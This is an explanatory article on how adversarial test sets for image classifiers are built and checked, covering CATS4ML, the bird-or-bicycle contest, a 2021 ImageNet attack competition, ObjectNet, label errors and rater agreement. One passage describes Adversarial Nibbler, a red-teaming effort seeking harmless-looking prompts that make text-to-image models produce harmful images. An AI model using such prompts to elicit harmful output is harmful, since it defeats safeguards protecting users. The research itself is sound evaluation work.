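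The published count of duplicates doesn't distinguish between two people who found the same photo and one person who submitted it twice. Contributors who used the same viewer would tend to come across the same photos first, which makes an estimate of the pool's size based on duplicates too low. So there is no good way to tell from the published figures whether the ten contributors had found nearly all the photos in the pool or only a few.

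### What Google released

Google's GitHub release contains the submitted image-label pairs and, for each pair, a verdict combined from five human ratings. The pairs are included as collected, so a developer who wants only confirmed errors has to select them. The combined verdicts are also less helpful for borderline pairs than the individual votes would be. Parrish and colleagues later collected many more ratings for their 2024 study and promised to release them as a supplement.

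The organizers' own accounts of the challenge differ on several details. The announcement and the slides give 24 target labels, while the 2024 paper lists 23. The challenge ran for three months, from January to April 2021, according to the dataset's GitHub description as copied by Gitstar Ranking, a website that ranks GitHub projects, but the 2024 paper gives four months. The earlier accounts connect the challenge with HCOMP 2020, a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing, while the 2024 paper connects it with HCOMP 2021. The 2024 paper is the better source for the results because it gives exact counts, and its figures for the 23 labels add up to its total of 10,668.

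The Open Images version is also in doubt. Paritosh (2021), *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, names version 6, while the 2024 paper names version 4. But the 2024 paper also mentions outlines of objects, which were new in version 5, according to the Open Images website. The difference probably matters little for the photos, since both versions have the same number in the training, validation and test sets. It matters more for the labels, because version 6 has 164.8 million machine-generated labels on its training photos, more than twice as many as version 4, so contributors would have seen different search results depending on the version.

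Paritosh called the result a "black-swan" test set, after the term for a rare event that nobody expects. Other researchers seem to have made little use of it. *Wikibench* (2024), a paper about having Wikipedia's community select data for testing AI, cites the 2021 paper, but no later study appears to have tested other classifiers on the CATS4ML images.

The approach itself has had more influence. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Parrish, Bartolo and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. Contributors looked for prompts, such as "a horse sleeping in ketchup", that seem harmless but produce harmful images, and the most varied submissions earned a creativity badge. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that the first round had no participants from Africa, so the organizers held the second in Sub-Saharan Africa.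 For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India, where 524 contributors submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images.

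## What changes when contributors make the images instead of picking them?

CATS4ML's contributors had to choose from a fixed pool of photos, a limit that people who make their own images don't have. Some organizers have let contestants create or alter pictures to fool a classifier. Workers for ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, instead followed instructions on exactly what to photograph, and no classifier was tested until the collection was finished.

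### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest between defenders, who build classifiers, and attackers, who try to fool them. Attackers could use any picture of a bird or a bicycle, whereas most earlier work had limited them to small changes in a given image. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggested that attackers photograph birds, render them with 3D software, combine several pictures or use a generative model.

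A defender's classifier answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get its complete code and win if they find one image that every rater calls a bird and the classifier calls a bicycle, or the reverse. The classifier may abstain on any image an attacker sends, so only confident errors count. To prevent it from abstaining on everything, the rules require it to answer on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle photos, and to get all of those answers right.

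The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and attackers who broke defences would share the other half. This scoring produces no accuracy figure, because a classifier loses as soon as it gets one attack confidently wrong, even if it handled the previous 10,000 correctly.

The organizers couldn't know in advance what an attacker's picture would show, so the contest depended on human raters. At least three would say whether the image contained a bird and whether it contained a bicycle, counting toys and drawings. The image passed only if all of them answered "definitely yes" to one question and "definitely no" to the other. Answering "definitely" meant that the rater was also confident that no other rater would guess the opposite. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half of the image, with no part cut off or covered. It also had to be real or a photorealistic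 rendering.

These conditions protect defenders from unfair pictures, but they also exclude many fair ones, so "any picture" is much narrower than it sounds. A picture of a bicycle half hidden by a parked car wouldn't qualify, though few people would hesitate to name the bicycle. Neither would the equivalent of the snow-covered stop signs that AdaVision's users found.

Attackers could submit up to ten images a day, and Brown and colleagues expected them to upload a similar image after a rejection. Repeated attempts might also get a doubtful image accepted. If each of three raters would pass it half the time, all three would pass it one time in eight. Defenders could then appeal to a review board.

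The organizers planned to open the contest to attackers once somebody had beaten a warm-up round. For that round, they made 2,100 images themselves by perturbing, rotating and shifting photos. Google's baseline, a network trained on ImageNet, got 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images right but only 1.6% and 4.0% of the two perturbed sets. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defence that scored 100% on everything. The project's GitHub page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, still lists this as a claim that the organizers are verifying, describes the full contest as in preparation, and shows only warm-up results.

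Beating the warm-up means little by itself, because Brown and colleagues had already written a defence that did so in a few lines of code. It added random noise to each image and rounded the classifier's output to 0 or 1, which completely stopped the attacks behind both perturbed sets without solving the underlying problem. Developers can game any fixed set of hard images in a similar way, so the organizers wanted attackers who could respond to each new defence. The contest produced a careful set of rules but no evidence of how often free attacks would have succeeded.

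### The 2021 ImageNet competition

A competition that was completed gave its entrants less freedom. Chen, Mao and colleagues, who describe it in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), supplied 15 photos for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, all of which their target models classified correctly. Entrants altered the photos to make the models misclassify them. The changes could be large and visible as long as people still saw the same thing. According to *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K* (Su, 2021), the $100,000 in prizes also covered a second track on attacks against defended models.

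Software scored the first two rounds, each with 5,000 photos:

score = 100 × A × N × P

Here A is the share of altered images that the target models got wrong. N is √(1 − min(F, 200)/200), where F is a statistical distance between the altered images as a group and the originals. P is √(1 − 2(d − 0.2)), where d measures how different an altered image looks from its own original, with values below 0.2 raised to 0.2 and values above 0.7 lowered to 0.7. All three factors run from 0 to 1, so a team that fooled the models every time still scored zero if every altered image had a d of 0.7 or more.

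Chen and colleagues included P mainly to stop entrants from submitting examples found online, which they considered meaningless for this competition. The whole task in CATS4ML was to find existing pictures that defeat a classifier, and doing that here would have counted as cheating.

In the final, teams submitted programs instead of images. The organizers ran these on 5,000 photos the teams hadn't seen, and people judged the results that fooled the target model. Five raters compared each altered image with its original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. Five also rated its quality on a five-level scale, from practically identical to barely recognizable. The final score was the sum of m × q/5 over all successful images, where m is 1 if the majority saw no change of meaning and 0 otherwise, and q is the average quality. Chen and colleagues list level 1 as the best, but their formula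 gives higher numbers a higher score, so they presumably reversed the scale. A perfect score would then be 5,000.

Showing raters the original makes this test easier to pass than the bird-or-bicycle one. Someone who has just seen a clear photo of a teapot can recognize the teapot in a badly damaged copy, but someone who sees only the copy may not. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people evaluate unrestricted adversarial examples, notes that researchers often define the term imprecisely. It lists several informal conditions, including that a person who sees only the altered image doesn't notice the modification. The competition didn't test this condition. For simplicity, *SCOOTER*'s definition excludes images made from scratch, so it wouldn't cover a new photograph of a bird.

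The top five teams were:

| Team | Images that fooled the models, round 1 | Round 2 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87.0% | 82.8% | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 46.1% | 76.0% | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8% | 76.6% | 1,861 |
| Advers | 95.1% | 80.0% | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 78.3% | 80.0% | 1,805 |

The final scores alone can't be converted into error rates, because a score of 2,210 could come from 2,210 flawless images or from 4,420 with half marks for quality. Chen and colleagues attribute GoodAdv's second place to most of its images looking good. But the winners' section of the report puts their own average quality at 2.85 out of 5 and GoodAdv's at 2.3. If both averages are right, GoodAdv fooled the model on about 92% of the final photos and the winners on about 78%, so GoodAdv's strength was its number of successes rather than its image quality.

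The size of the competition is also unclear. Chen and colleagues count 3,007 submissions from around 100 teams, but the winners report finishing first among 1,559 teams in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022). The figure of 1,559 may include teams that registered but never submitted anything.

### Photographs made to order

Most test photos come from sites like Flickr, where people post pictures they want to share, and these tend to show objects in their usual places and positions. A classifier can therefore do well by learning that chairs stand upright on floors. To avoid this, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph objects at home and randomly assigning the room, camera angle and rotation.

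ObjectNet covers 313 household objects, the ones left from a list of 420 after removing those that were rare, confusing, dangerous, private or hard to move. A worker on Mechanical Turk saw ten object names and chose one that was available, or asked for ten more. The app showed no example pictures, because these might have led everyone to look for the same kind of chair. It then assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom) and one of three camera angles. A box with labelled faces appeared over the camera view in one of 50 rotations, and the worker turned the object until its front and top matched the box. Workers could do this to within about 20 degrees. Each photo took about a minute and a half and cost about 25 cents in wages.

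The rooms, angles and rotations make 600 combinations, but the finished set has only about 160 photos per object, so most combinations are missing for each object.

The group checked all 95,824 photos, from 5,982 workers, and kept 50,000. About 23% were pictures of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. About 20% came from places where many Mechanical Turk workers share a building, so their photos had the same backgrounds. Around 10% showed the wrong room, a face or other private information. Some photos had several of these faults. The group told checkers to reject only clear violations, so that the set wouldn't be limited to photos that are easy for people. The bird-or-bicycle rule was much stricter, since one rater's doubt was enough to exclude an image.

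Classifiers' answers had almost no influence on which photos the group kept. The partial exception is the screen photos, which workers took against instructions. The group removed them because models generally classify them very easily, and keeping them would probably have raised the scores.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 classes that the two collections share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photos of the same classes. The drop was about the same for top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the official label is among the five highest-scoring ones. ResNet-152, the 2016 model, had a top-1 accuracy of 29%. Better models did better on both collections, but the gap didn't close. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in the photos correctly about 95% of the time.

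### What caused the fall?

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop in accuracy to the conditions they varied. For ResNet-152, they report a gap between the best and worst settings of about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. But they ranked the settings separately for each class before averaging, which creates a gap even where the setting has no effect.

Suppose a model recognizes 29% of a class's photos, whatever the room. With 160 photos, each room has about 40, and chance alone gives the measured accuracy in a room a standard deviation of √(0.29 × 0.71 / 40), or about 7 points. On average, the best of four rooms then beats the worst by about 15 points, as much as the reported gap. Chance probably has a slightly smaller effect in the real data, since accuracy on many classes is far above or below 29%. Rooms may well matter, but this analysis doesn't show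 that they do. Choosing each class's best settings would also raise accuracy whatever caused the drop from ImageNet, so the group's finding that this nearly restores ImageNet levels is also weak evidence about the cause.

Their retraining experiment is more convincing. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photos and tested it on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photos per class, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other collections, eight photos per class had typically added about 37 points. The model's errors were therefore not only due to some superficial feature of the new photos that it could have learned from a few examples.

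Borji (2020) proposed a simpler cause in *ObjectNet Dataset*. ImageNet photos often show a single object close up, while an ObjectNet photo of a banana may include other things on the kitchen counter. A classifier that names one of those other things is marked wrong, as with the computer mouse on the desk. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photos from the shared classes and ran six classifiers on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy on bananas rose from about 27% to 70%.

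How much this explains depends on the baseline. Cropping added 20 to 30 points to the accuracy Borji measured on whole photos, but his cropped results were only 10 to 15 points above the whole-photo results Barbu and colleagues had published. Their code wasn't available to him. Borji suggests in the later version of his study, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), that they may have got higher scores by combining a model's answers to several altered copies of each photo, which he didn't do.

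If cropping recovers 10 to 15 points of the original 40 to 45 point drop, 25 to 35 points remain. Borji estimates that at least 15 would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the published results. Clutter could therefore account for about a quarter to two-thirds of the drop. Borji's comparison with and without cropping used the same code, so it measures the effect of cropping more cleanly and makes a remaining drop of only 15 points unlikely. But nobody can be sure that cropping would raise the published scores by as much.

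Cropping shows the classifier where to look, though, and users of an app rarely do that. Borji also cropped only the ObjectNet photos. Some ImageNet photos contain several objects too, so cropping both sets might leave a larger gap. The top-5 results are another reason to doubt that clutter explains the whole gap, because a classifier with five guesses can name a few neighbouring objects and still include the banana. Borji answers that all five guesses may be other objects in the photo.

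Some of the photos were also bad test items. Borji found wrong labels on a pillow, a skirt and a tray. He also thought people would find one shovel and one tennis racket extremely difficult to recognize. In the 2021 version, he writes that a large number of ObjectNet photos are hard even for people to recognize, though he calls this part of his analysis somewhat anecdotal. The 95% human accuracy suggests a smaller problem, but that figure comes from seven people looking at whole scenes, where the surroundings help people recognize the object.

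### What each method controls

Altering a photo gives the clearest link between cause and error. The target model classified the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, so the alteration must have caused the failure. ObjectNet's random instructions allow comparisons between groups of photos, but not between two pictures of the same chair that differ only in the room. In a set picked from existing photos, a model could misclassify a canoe because of the light, the angle, the people in it or all three.

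| Method | Who chooses the image | Does a model's error decide admission? | How natural is the image? | What a low score can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a pool (CATS4ML) | Contributor, from existing photos | No, but it decides the points | Unaltered photo | The model fails on photos that people suspected would fool it |
| Photographing to order (ObjectNet) | Organizers set the scene at random; worker supplies the object | No | Unaltered photo in a staged, sometimes odd, position | The model depends on usual scenes, or names another object |
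| Free submission (bird-or-bicycle) | Attacker | Yes, for a winning image | Anything from a photo to a realistic rendering | At least one clear error exists |
| Altering given photos (2021 competition) | Organizers choose the photo; entrant's program changes it | Yes: right before, wrong after | Visibly altered in some cases | Deliberate changes can make the model fail |

None of these methods measures how often a classifier fails in everyday use. ObjectNet comes closest because nobody selected its photos for fooling a model, but its random rotations include many chairs lying on their backs. Barbu and colleagues conclude that many applications will perform much worse than ordinary test sets suggest. This is plausible for a household robot, which will encounter objects in odd positions, but less plausible for a program that sorts product photos.

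A collector's choices can also make a test set hard, even without a target model. For *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, Borji (2023) collected 8,060 images from web searches and image generators, favouring odd ones, and three people confirmed every label. The best classifier in his main comparison reached about 60% top-1 accuracy. His "person" category includes figures made of wire, clay and matches. MEGVII's commercial person detector found about 16% of the category's 1,217 images, and Microsoft's object detector found 27.4%, even though "sculpture", "doll" and "snowman" also counted as correct. A detector's purpose determines whether missing a man made of matches is a mistake. The bird-or-bicycle rules avoid that question by rejecting depictions, while D2O counts every such miss as an error.

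## How are submissions independently checked, and what if the checkers disagree?

Every test set has some wrong labels, but in an ordinary one they do limited harm. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 images wrong, and a random 2% of the labels are also wrong. Then 190 of its 9,500 correct answers count as errors. This raises the apparent errors to about 690 and lowers measured accuracy from 95% to about 93%.

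An adversarial test set keeps only the 690 images. The classifier actually got 190 of them right, or 28%, so labelling mistakes that cost two points before now affect more than a quarter of the set. If e is the classifier's true error rate and w is the share of wrong labels, the share of false errors is

w(1 − e) / [w(1 − e) + e]

If 2% of the labels are again wrong but the classifier errs on only 1% of images, two-thirds of the apparent errors in the resulting set come from wrong labels.

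Two percent is a modest assumption, since *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets. For that estimate, people checked labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious.

Real labelling mistakes aren't random, so the formula is only a rough guide. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet's validation images, using the new labels from Volkov and colleagues to decide which of the original ones were wrong:

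| Images kept | Share of all images | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 got wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers got wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

The 28% matches the invented example only by chance, since both error rates are much higher here. If every wrong label had produced an apparent error, the figure would have been about 44%, so ResNet-50 must have predicted the same wrong label on more than a third of the mislabelled images, perhaps because its training labels contain similar mistakes.

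Requiring more classifiers to fail on an image before keeping it removes correctly labelled images faster than mislabelled ones. All 66 classifiers failed on about a fifth of the mislabelled images, compared with fewer than 2% of the others. Only 11% of the images that all 66 failed on had a correct label and showed a single labelled object, which is what someone collecting hard images wants.

People can remove many of the bad labels afterwards. ImageNet-A's builders picked clear images by hand after filtering. An annotator who labelled a sample of ImageNet-A for Guo without seeing the official labels estimated that 10% of them were wrong, about the same share as in ImageNet itself. ImageNet-Hard is a set of images that CLIP misclassified in each of 324 zoomed crops. Its builders removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the images they took from ImageNet still have no correct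 label among the accepted answers.

Correcting those answers changed the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard by only about one point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. Wrong labels may therefore matter less for ranking models than for studying individual failures, where someone might try to explain an error the model never made.

### Reviewing errors one at a time

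The problem also shows up when experts look at a good classifier's remaining errors. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every apparent error that ViT-3B, a large classifier, made on 20,000 ImageNet images. An earlier project had recorded several valid labels for many of these images, so naming a second object in the picture often counted as correct. ViT-3B still gave 676 answers that matched none of the accepted labels.

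A panel of five reviewed the classifier's answers. For each image, the members saw the classifier's answer and its score, the accepted labels, and any labels that earlier reviewers had rejected. They could also look at other images of the same class to see how ImageNet uses the class name. Earlier reviewers had not judged 221 of the answers. The panel members judged these independently, discussed any disagreements, and then took a majority vote.

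The discussion mattered because one member sometimes noticed evidence that the other four had missed. In one photo, the classifier had identified a car as a taxi, but only its yellow paint suggested that it was one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found the same car model and licence plate design.

The panel struck out 298 of the 676 apparent errors (44%) because the classifier's answer was correct or unclear, or because the official label was bad. ViT-3B's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. The 298 images are only 1.5% of the 20,000, but they made up nearly half of the apparent errors because the classifier made so few real ones. The panel also struck out 47 of 100 apparent errors in a sample from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that closely follows ImageNet's original method, and 92 of 198 previously unreviewed answers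 from a second classifier.

This kind of review favours the classifier. If a label was wrong and the classifier gave the same wrong answer, the panel never saw the image. Its members also knew the classifier's answer, which may have made them more willing to accept it. Still, they judged about 40% of the remaining errors to be major, meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong.

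Vasudevan and colleagues used experts because earlier studies had found that untrained raters struggle with these images. But even an expert may be less reliable than a classifier when choosing between two species of lizard. On the revised labels, the best human labeller from an earlier study beat ViT-3B on objects (99.0% to 98.1%) but did worse on animals and other organisms (95.4% to 97.4%). CATS4ML's raters had an easier job because its labels were words like "bird" and "muffin".

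Another model would be a cheaper checker, but it may miss the same errors. On the ImageNet-A sample, Guo's two vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, flagged only 4.0% of the labels as wrong, while the human annotator flagged 10%.

Altered images need checking for a different reason, because the original label may no longer fit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues altered the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 255. Their best classifier misclassified 2,629 of the altered images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then tried to label those 2,629. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence.

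Even under this lenient rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the alteration led both the classifier and most of the people to choose the same wrong class. Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three colleagues are a small panel, but the result shows that a strict limit on pixel changes doesn't guarantee that the label still fits the image.

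### The checks in CATS4ML

According to the organizers' slides, *CATS4ML*, people verified each image-label pair before the comparison with the machine's label. For their 2024 study, Parrish and colleagues then had everything checked again, much more heavily:

| | Task 1 | Expert review | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the label fit the image? | Why did the models err? | Is the machine's answer correct, and if not, why? |
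| Pairs | 10,668 | 2,035 | 8,326 |
| Judges per pair | 19 (7 from the US, 7 from India, 5 from Canada) | 2 | 14 (7 from the US, 7 from India) |
| Judges in total | 41 | 2 | 56 |

Raters in Task 1 got no special training, because the pairs went into a system that professional raters already used for other jobs. They saw one photo at a time and chose between, for example, "Bird", "Not Bird" and "Unable to tell". They couldn't go back to earlier photos. Each judgement took 5.6 seconds on average.

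Two members of the research team then examined about 2,000 pairs and listed seven reasons for the models' errors. Task 2 used this list and covered the pairs on which at least one model's answer had differed from the majority's in Task 1 or on which the raters had disagreed significantly. Its 56 raters, none of whom had worked on Task 1, read definitions of the seven reasons. They then saw each photo with its label and a machine's yes-or-no answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. If they thought it was wrong, they also had to choose a reason.

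To combine the two tasks, Parrish and colleagues converted the answers from Task 2 into votes on the label. If a rater marked the machine's "no" for "canoe" as an error, that counted as a vote that the photo showed a canoe. A pair became a "clear yes" if at least 66% of the votes were that the label fitted, and a "clear no" if at least 66% were that it didn't. All other pairs were ambiguous, whether raters had disagreed or had often answered that they were unsure. This produced 4,300 clear yes pairs (40.3%), 2,264 clear no pairs (21.2%) and 4,104 ambiguous pairs (38.5%).

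Some clear verdicts will be due to chance. If each rater is equally likely to say yes or no to a photo, at least 66% of 19 votes will agree about one time in six. With 33 votes, the total for a pair that went through both tasks, this will happen about one time in twelve. With five votes per pair, as in Google's public release, it would happen more than one time in three.

Wrong verdicts do the most damage among the 710 pairs on which all six models' answers contradicted the raters' verdicts. On another 1,784 pairs, all six models' answers matched the verdicts. If 2% of the verdicts were wrong at random, about 36 pairs that every model had got right would end up among the 710. That is 5% of them, compared with 28% in the example with 10,000 ordinary images. The share is lower here because the contributors had already raised the proportion of real model errors.

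The checking took 319,256 judgements in total, with 19 on each of 10,668 pairs and 14 on each of 8,326. That is about 450 for each of the 710 pairs that defeated all six models. The average workload reported for the raters in Task 1 implies slightly fewer, but still more than 400 for each of those 710. Across all 4,780 clear pairs that defeated at least one model, the average is about 67 judgements per pair. At 5.6 seconds per judgement, Task 1 alone took around 300 hours. An earlier version of the study reports 91.2 hours, but that would cover only five or six judgements per pair.

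Stopping early would have saved some of this without changing any verdict in Task 1. Thirteen of 19 votes meet the 66% threshold, so once 13 raters had agreed on a pair, the remaining votes couldn't change the verdict.

### How much did the raters agree?

The percentage of matching votes is a poor measure of agreement, because some votes match by chance. If 90% of all votes are yes, two raters who vote at random in that proportion will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Parrish and colleagues used, corrects for this:

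α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, which for yes-or-no votes is how often two votes on the same image differ. D_e is the expected disagreement, which is how often two votes drawn at random from all the votes on all the images would differ. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters judge ten photos. They both say yes to six, both say no to two, and split on the other two, so D_o is 0.20. Of their 20 votes, 14 are yes and 6 are no, which makes D_e 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.44. Alpha is then 0.55. The second row of this table shows what happens if they also agree on eight photos, but say yes to all eight:

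| Both yes | Both no | Split | D_o | D_e | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The raters agree on 80% of the photos in both cases. In the second case, they never agree that a photo doesn't fit the label, so we can't tell from the 80% figure whether they can recognize such a photo.

Alpha was 0.47 in Task 1 and 0.20 in Task 2, meaning that disagreement was 53% of the level expected by chance in Task 1 and 80% in Task 2. Agreement was low for a question as simple as whether a photo shows a bird, but contributors had picked the photos to be confusing.

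The alphas of 0.47 for Task 1 and 0.20 for Task 2 aren't fairly comparable, because Task 2 left out 2,342 pairs. Most of these had caused little trouble for either raters or models, and leaving them out would have lowered alpha under any wording. The drop therefore doesn't show that asking about the machine's answer made people less consistent. On the pairs that went through both tasks, raters reached a clear verdict more often in Task 2 (66%) than in Task 1 (56%). A larger share of their clear verdicts in Task 2 were also yes, which reduces the expected disagreement, as in the second row of the table, and may account for part of the drop in alpha.

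### Disagreement over the label

Parrish and colleagues traced the disagreement to three sources: the label, the rater's country and the way the task put the question. The differences between labels are the easiest to see:

| Label | Ambiguous pairs | Share of the label's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 187 of 215 | 87% |
| Thanksgiving | 78 of 94 | 83% |
| Teacher | 41 of 57 | 72% |
| Bird | 1,433 of 2,781 | 52% |
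| Lipstick | 465 of 936 | 50% |
| Smile | 261 of 1,035 | 25% |
| Muffin | 92 of 539 | 17% |
| Chopsticks | 67 of 877 | 8% |
| Graduation | 3 of 55 | 5% |

Jobs and events are often ambiguous, but the table doesn't divide neatly into concrete and abstract words. Raters had little trouble with graduations, perhaps because of the gowns and caps, while more than a third of all ambiguous pairs are about birds. The shares also depend on what contributors chose to submit. Half of the submitted bird photos were ambiguous, but contributors chose photos they thought would confuse a machine, so the share among all bird photos is certainly lower.

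In Task 1, "unable to tell" was the most common answer for 2,039 pairs. Some of these photos don't contain enough information to decide. Nobody can tell from a picture of a turkey dinner whether it's Thanksgiving, for example. With other photos, everyone can see what is there but people apply the label differently. Raters disagreed or were unsure about whether "bird" covers a painting of a bird, a sports team's mascot or a whole roast chicken.

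A written rule can settle the second kind of case. When Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet, they had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and they introduced a mark for toys, drawings and other imitations. They had expected to write the guidelines in advance, but new cases kept turning up, so they revised the rules repeatedly. Their seven trained annotators could discuss the changes in a group chat, but organizers on a crowdsourcing platform have to set the rules before work begins and can't easily update them.

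Without a rule, a majority vote doesn't help much. Volkov and colleagues point out that it reduces random mistakes but not the biases raters share. If most people assume a painted bird doesn't count, 1,900 votes will give the same answer as 19. For classes that take specialist knowledge, they cite an earlier finding that a single expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels.

### Disagreement between countries

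In some of the published examples, raters from different countries voted very differently. For one drawing, 92% of the American votes were yes for "bird", while 86% of the Indian votes were "unable to tell". For another, two-thirds of the Americans said yes, 60% of the Canadians said no, and every Indian rater was unsure.

Across the whole set, however, the raters' country made little difference. Parrish and colleagues measured agreement between countries with a statistic related to alpha and on the same scale. Agreement between Indian and American raters was 0.54, about the same as among the Americans (0.57 in the published table, 0.53 in the earlier version). The lowest figure in Task 1 was 0.38, among the Canadians, but there were only five of them, so one rater with unusual habits could have caused it.

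Another analysis removed the differences between individual raters, then measured how much of the remaining variation in the votes each factor explained by itself. Country explained 1.0%, label 5.7% and task type 7.9%. All three effects were statistically significant, but with around 300,000 votes even a tiny effect would be.

Parrish and colleagues recommend recruiting raters from the communities that a model will affect. That is sensible for labels whose meaning depends on local customs, but these figures give it only weak support. English is also a dominant language in all three countries, so larger differences may exist elsewhere.

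### Disagreement caused by the question

When raters judged the machine's answer instead of the label itself, 35.8% of the verdicts changed. This table shows how the pairs moved:

| Verdict in Task 1 | Yes in Task 2 | No in Task 2 | Ambiguous in Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2,714 | 6 | 464 |
| No | 9 | 845 | 614 |
| Ambiguous | 1,561 | 325 | 1,787 |

Only 15 pairs switched between yes and no. Nearly all the changes were into or out of the ambiguous group, and they tended toward yes. Of the ambiguous pairs that became clear, 83% became a yes. Of the pairs with a clear no, 42% became ambiguous, compared with 15% of those with a clear yes.

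The wording can't explain all of the difference between the two tasks' results. The raters in Task 2 were different people, none of them Canadian. They had read guidelines, could correct earlier answers and had no reason to hurry on to the next photo. Some borderline pairs would also have changed if new raters had repeated Task 1. Repeating it on a sample would have shown how many, but the study didn't do this.

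The new question may have pulled raters toward the machine's answer. In one photo, 13 of 19 raters saw lipstick, but only 4 of 14 did when told that the machine's answer was no. For a photo of a possible canoe, the share of yes votes rose from 16% to 71% when raters were told that the machine's answer was yes. The study gives one randomly chosen example for each of the six kinds of change, and in five of them the votes moved toward the machine's answer. The exception is a photo of a red-breasted flycatcher, which most raters in Task 1 could not classify. In Task 2, 13 of 14 said it was a bird, although the machine's answer was no.

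Six examples are too few to show how common this influence is, but other researchers also worry about it. Volkov and colleagues list it as a limitation of their relabelling, because their annotators could see models' suggestions. The annotators for *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) also saw a model's 20 top guesses for each image, which kept them from overlooking objects but may have biased their choices. The risk is worse for an adversarial test set, because a rater who accepts the machine's wrong answer removes an error that the set is meant to collect. Task 1's plain question is safer for deciding what a photo shows, and raters can see the machine's answer later, when they are asked why the model erred.

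Two careful teams can relabel the same images and reach different verdicts. Volkov's annotators drew boxes around the objects they noticed in ImageNet's validation images. In ReaL, another relabelling, raters accepted or rejected labels that a group of models had proposed. According to Guo, the two relabellings agree for 86% of the images on whether the original label is right.

### What to do with ambiguous pairs

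CATS4ML's organizers had two aims that conflict when an image-label pair is ambiguous. Aroyo and Paritosh wanted test sets to include the natural ambiguity of real photographs, but the challenge also asked for images that people interpret reliably.

Discarding the ambiguous pairs, as Parrish and colleagues did when they counted the models' errors, satisfies the second aim but largely gives up the first. It also changes the composition of the set, leaving only 28 pairs for "coach" and 16 for "teacher" and raising the share of chopsticks from 8% to 12%. And it hides overconfidence, such as when a model is 99% confident that a photo shows a physician but most people can't tell.

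The second option is to keep the vote shares as soft labels, which record how many raters chose each answer instead of a single verdict. Suppose 12 of 19 raters say that a label fits an image. The pair just misses the 66% threshold, but its soft label is 0.63. One way to score a model is to square the difference between its score and the soft label. A model with a score of 0.60 then gets a penalty of 0.001, and one with a score of 0.99 gets 0.13. This serves the first aim well, because the ambiguity becomes part of the test. But soft labels don't fit the idea of a confident error, because neither yes nor no is wrong when raters split evenly.

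Soft labels also require a decision about how to count unsure votes. In Task 1, the flycatcher got six yes votes, one no and 12 "unable to tell". Leaving out the unsure votes gives a soft label of 0.86, counting each as half a yes gives 0.63, and counting them all as no gives 0.32. It may be better to keep the yes, no and unsure shares separate, although most classifiers have no output for "unable to tell". A vote share is also not quite equivalent to a classifier's score, because a score near 0.6 suggests that the model is uncertain, whereas a 60% share may come from people who are all certain but use the class name differently.

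Soft labels based on few votes are imprecise. With 19 votes on an evenly split photo, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points in either direction. CIFAR-10H, a set of human votes on CIFAR-10's test images, has about 50 votes per image, which reduces the margin to 14 points.

The third option is to collect more votes, which helps with pairs close to the threshold. If 70% of all possible raters would say yes to a photo, 19 votes give a clear yes only two times in three. Raising that rate to nine in ten takes about 200 votes. For the 4,104 ambiguous pairs, that would mean 820,800 judgements, more than twice as many as in the whole study.

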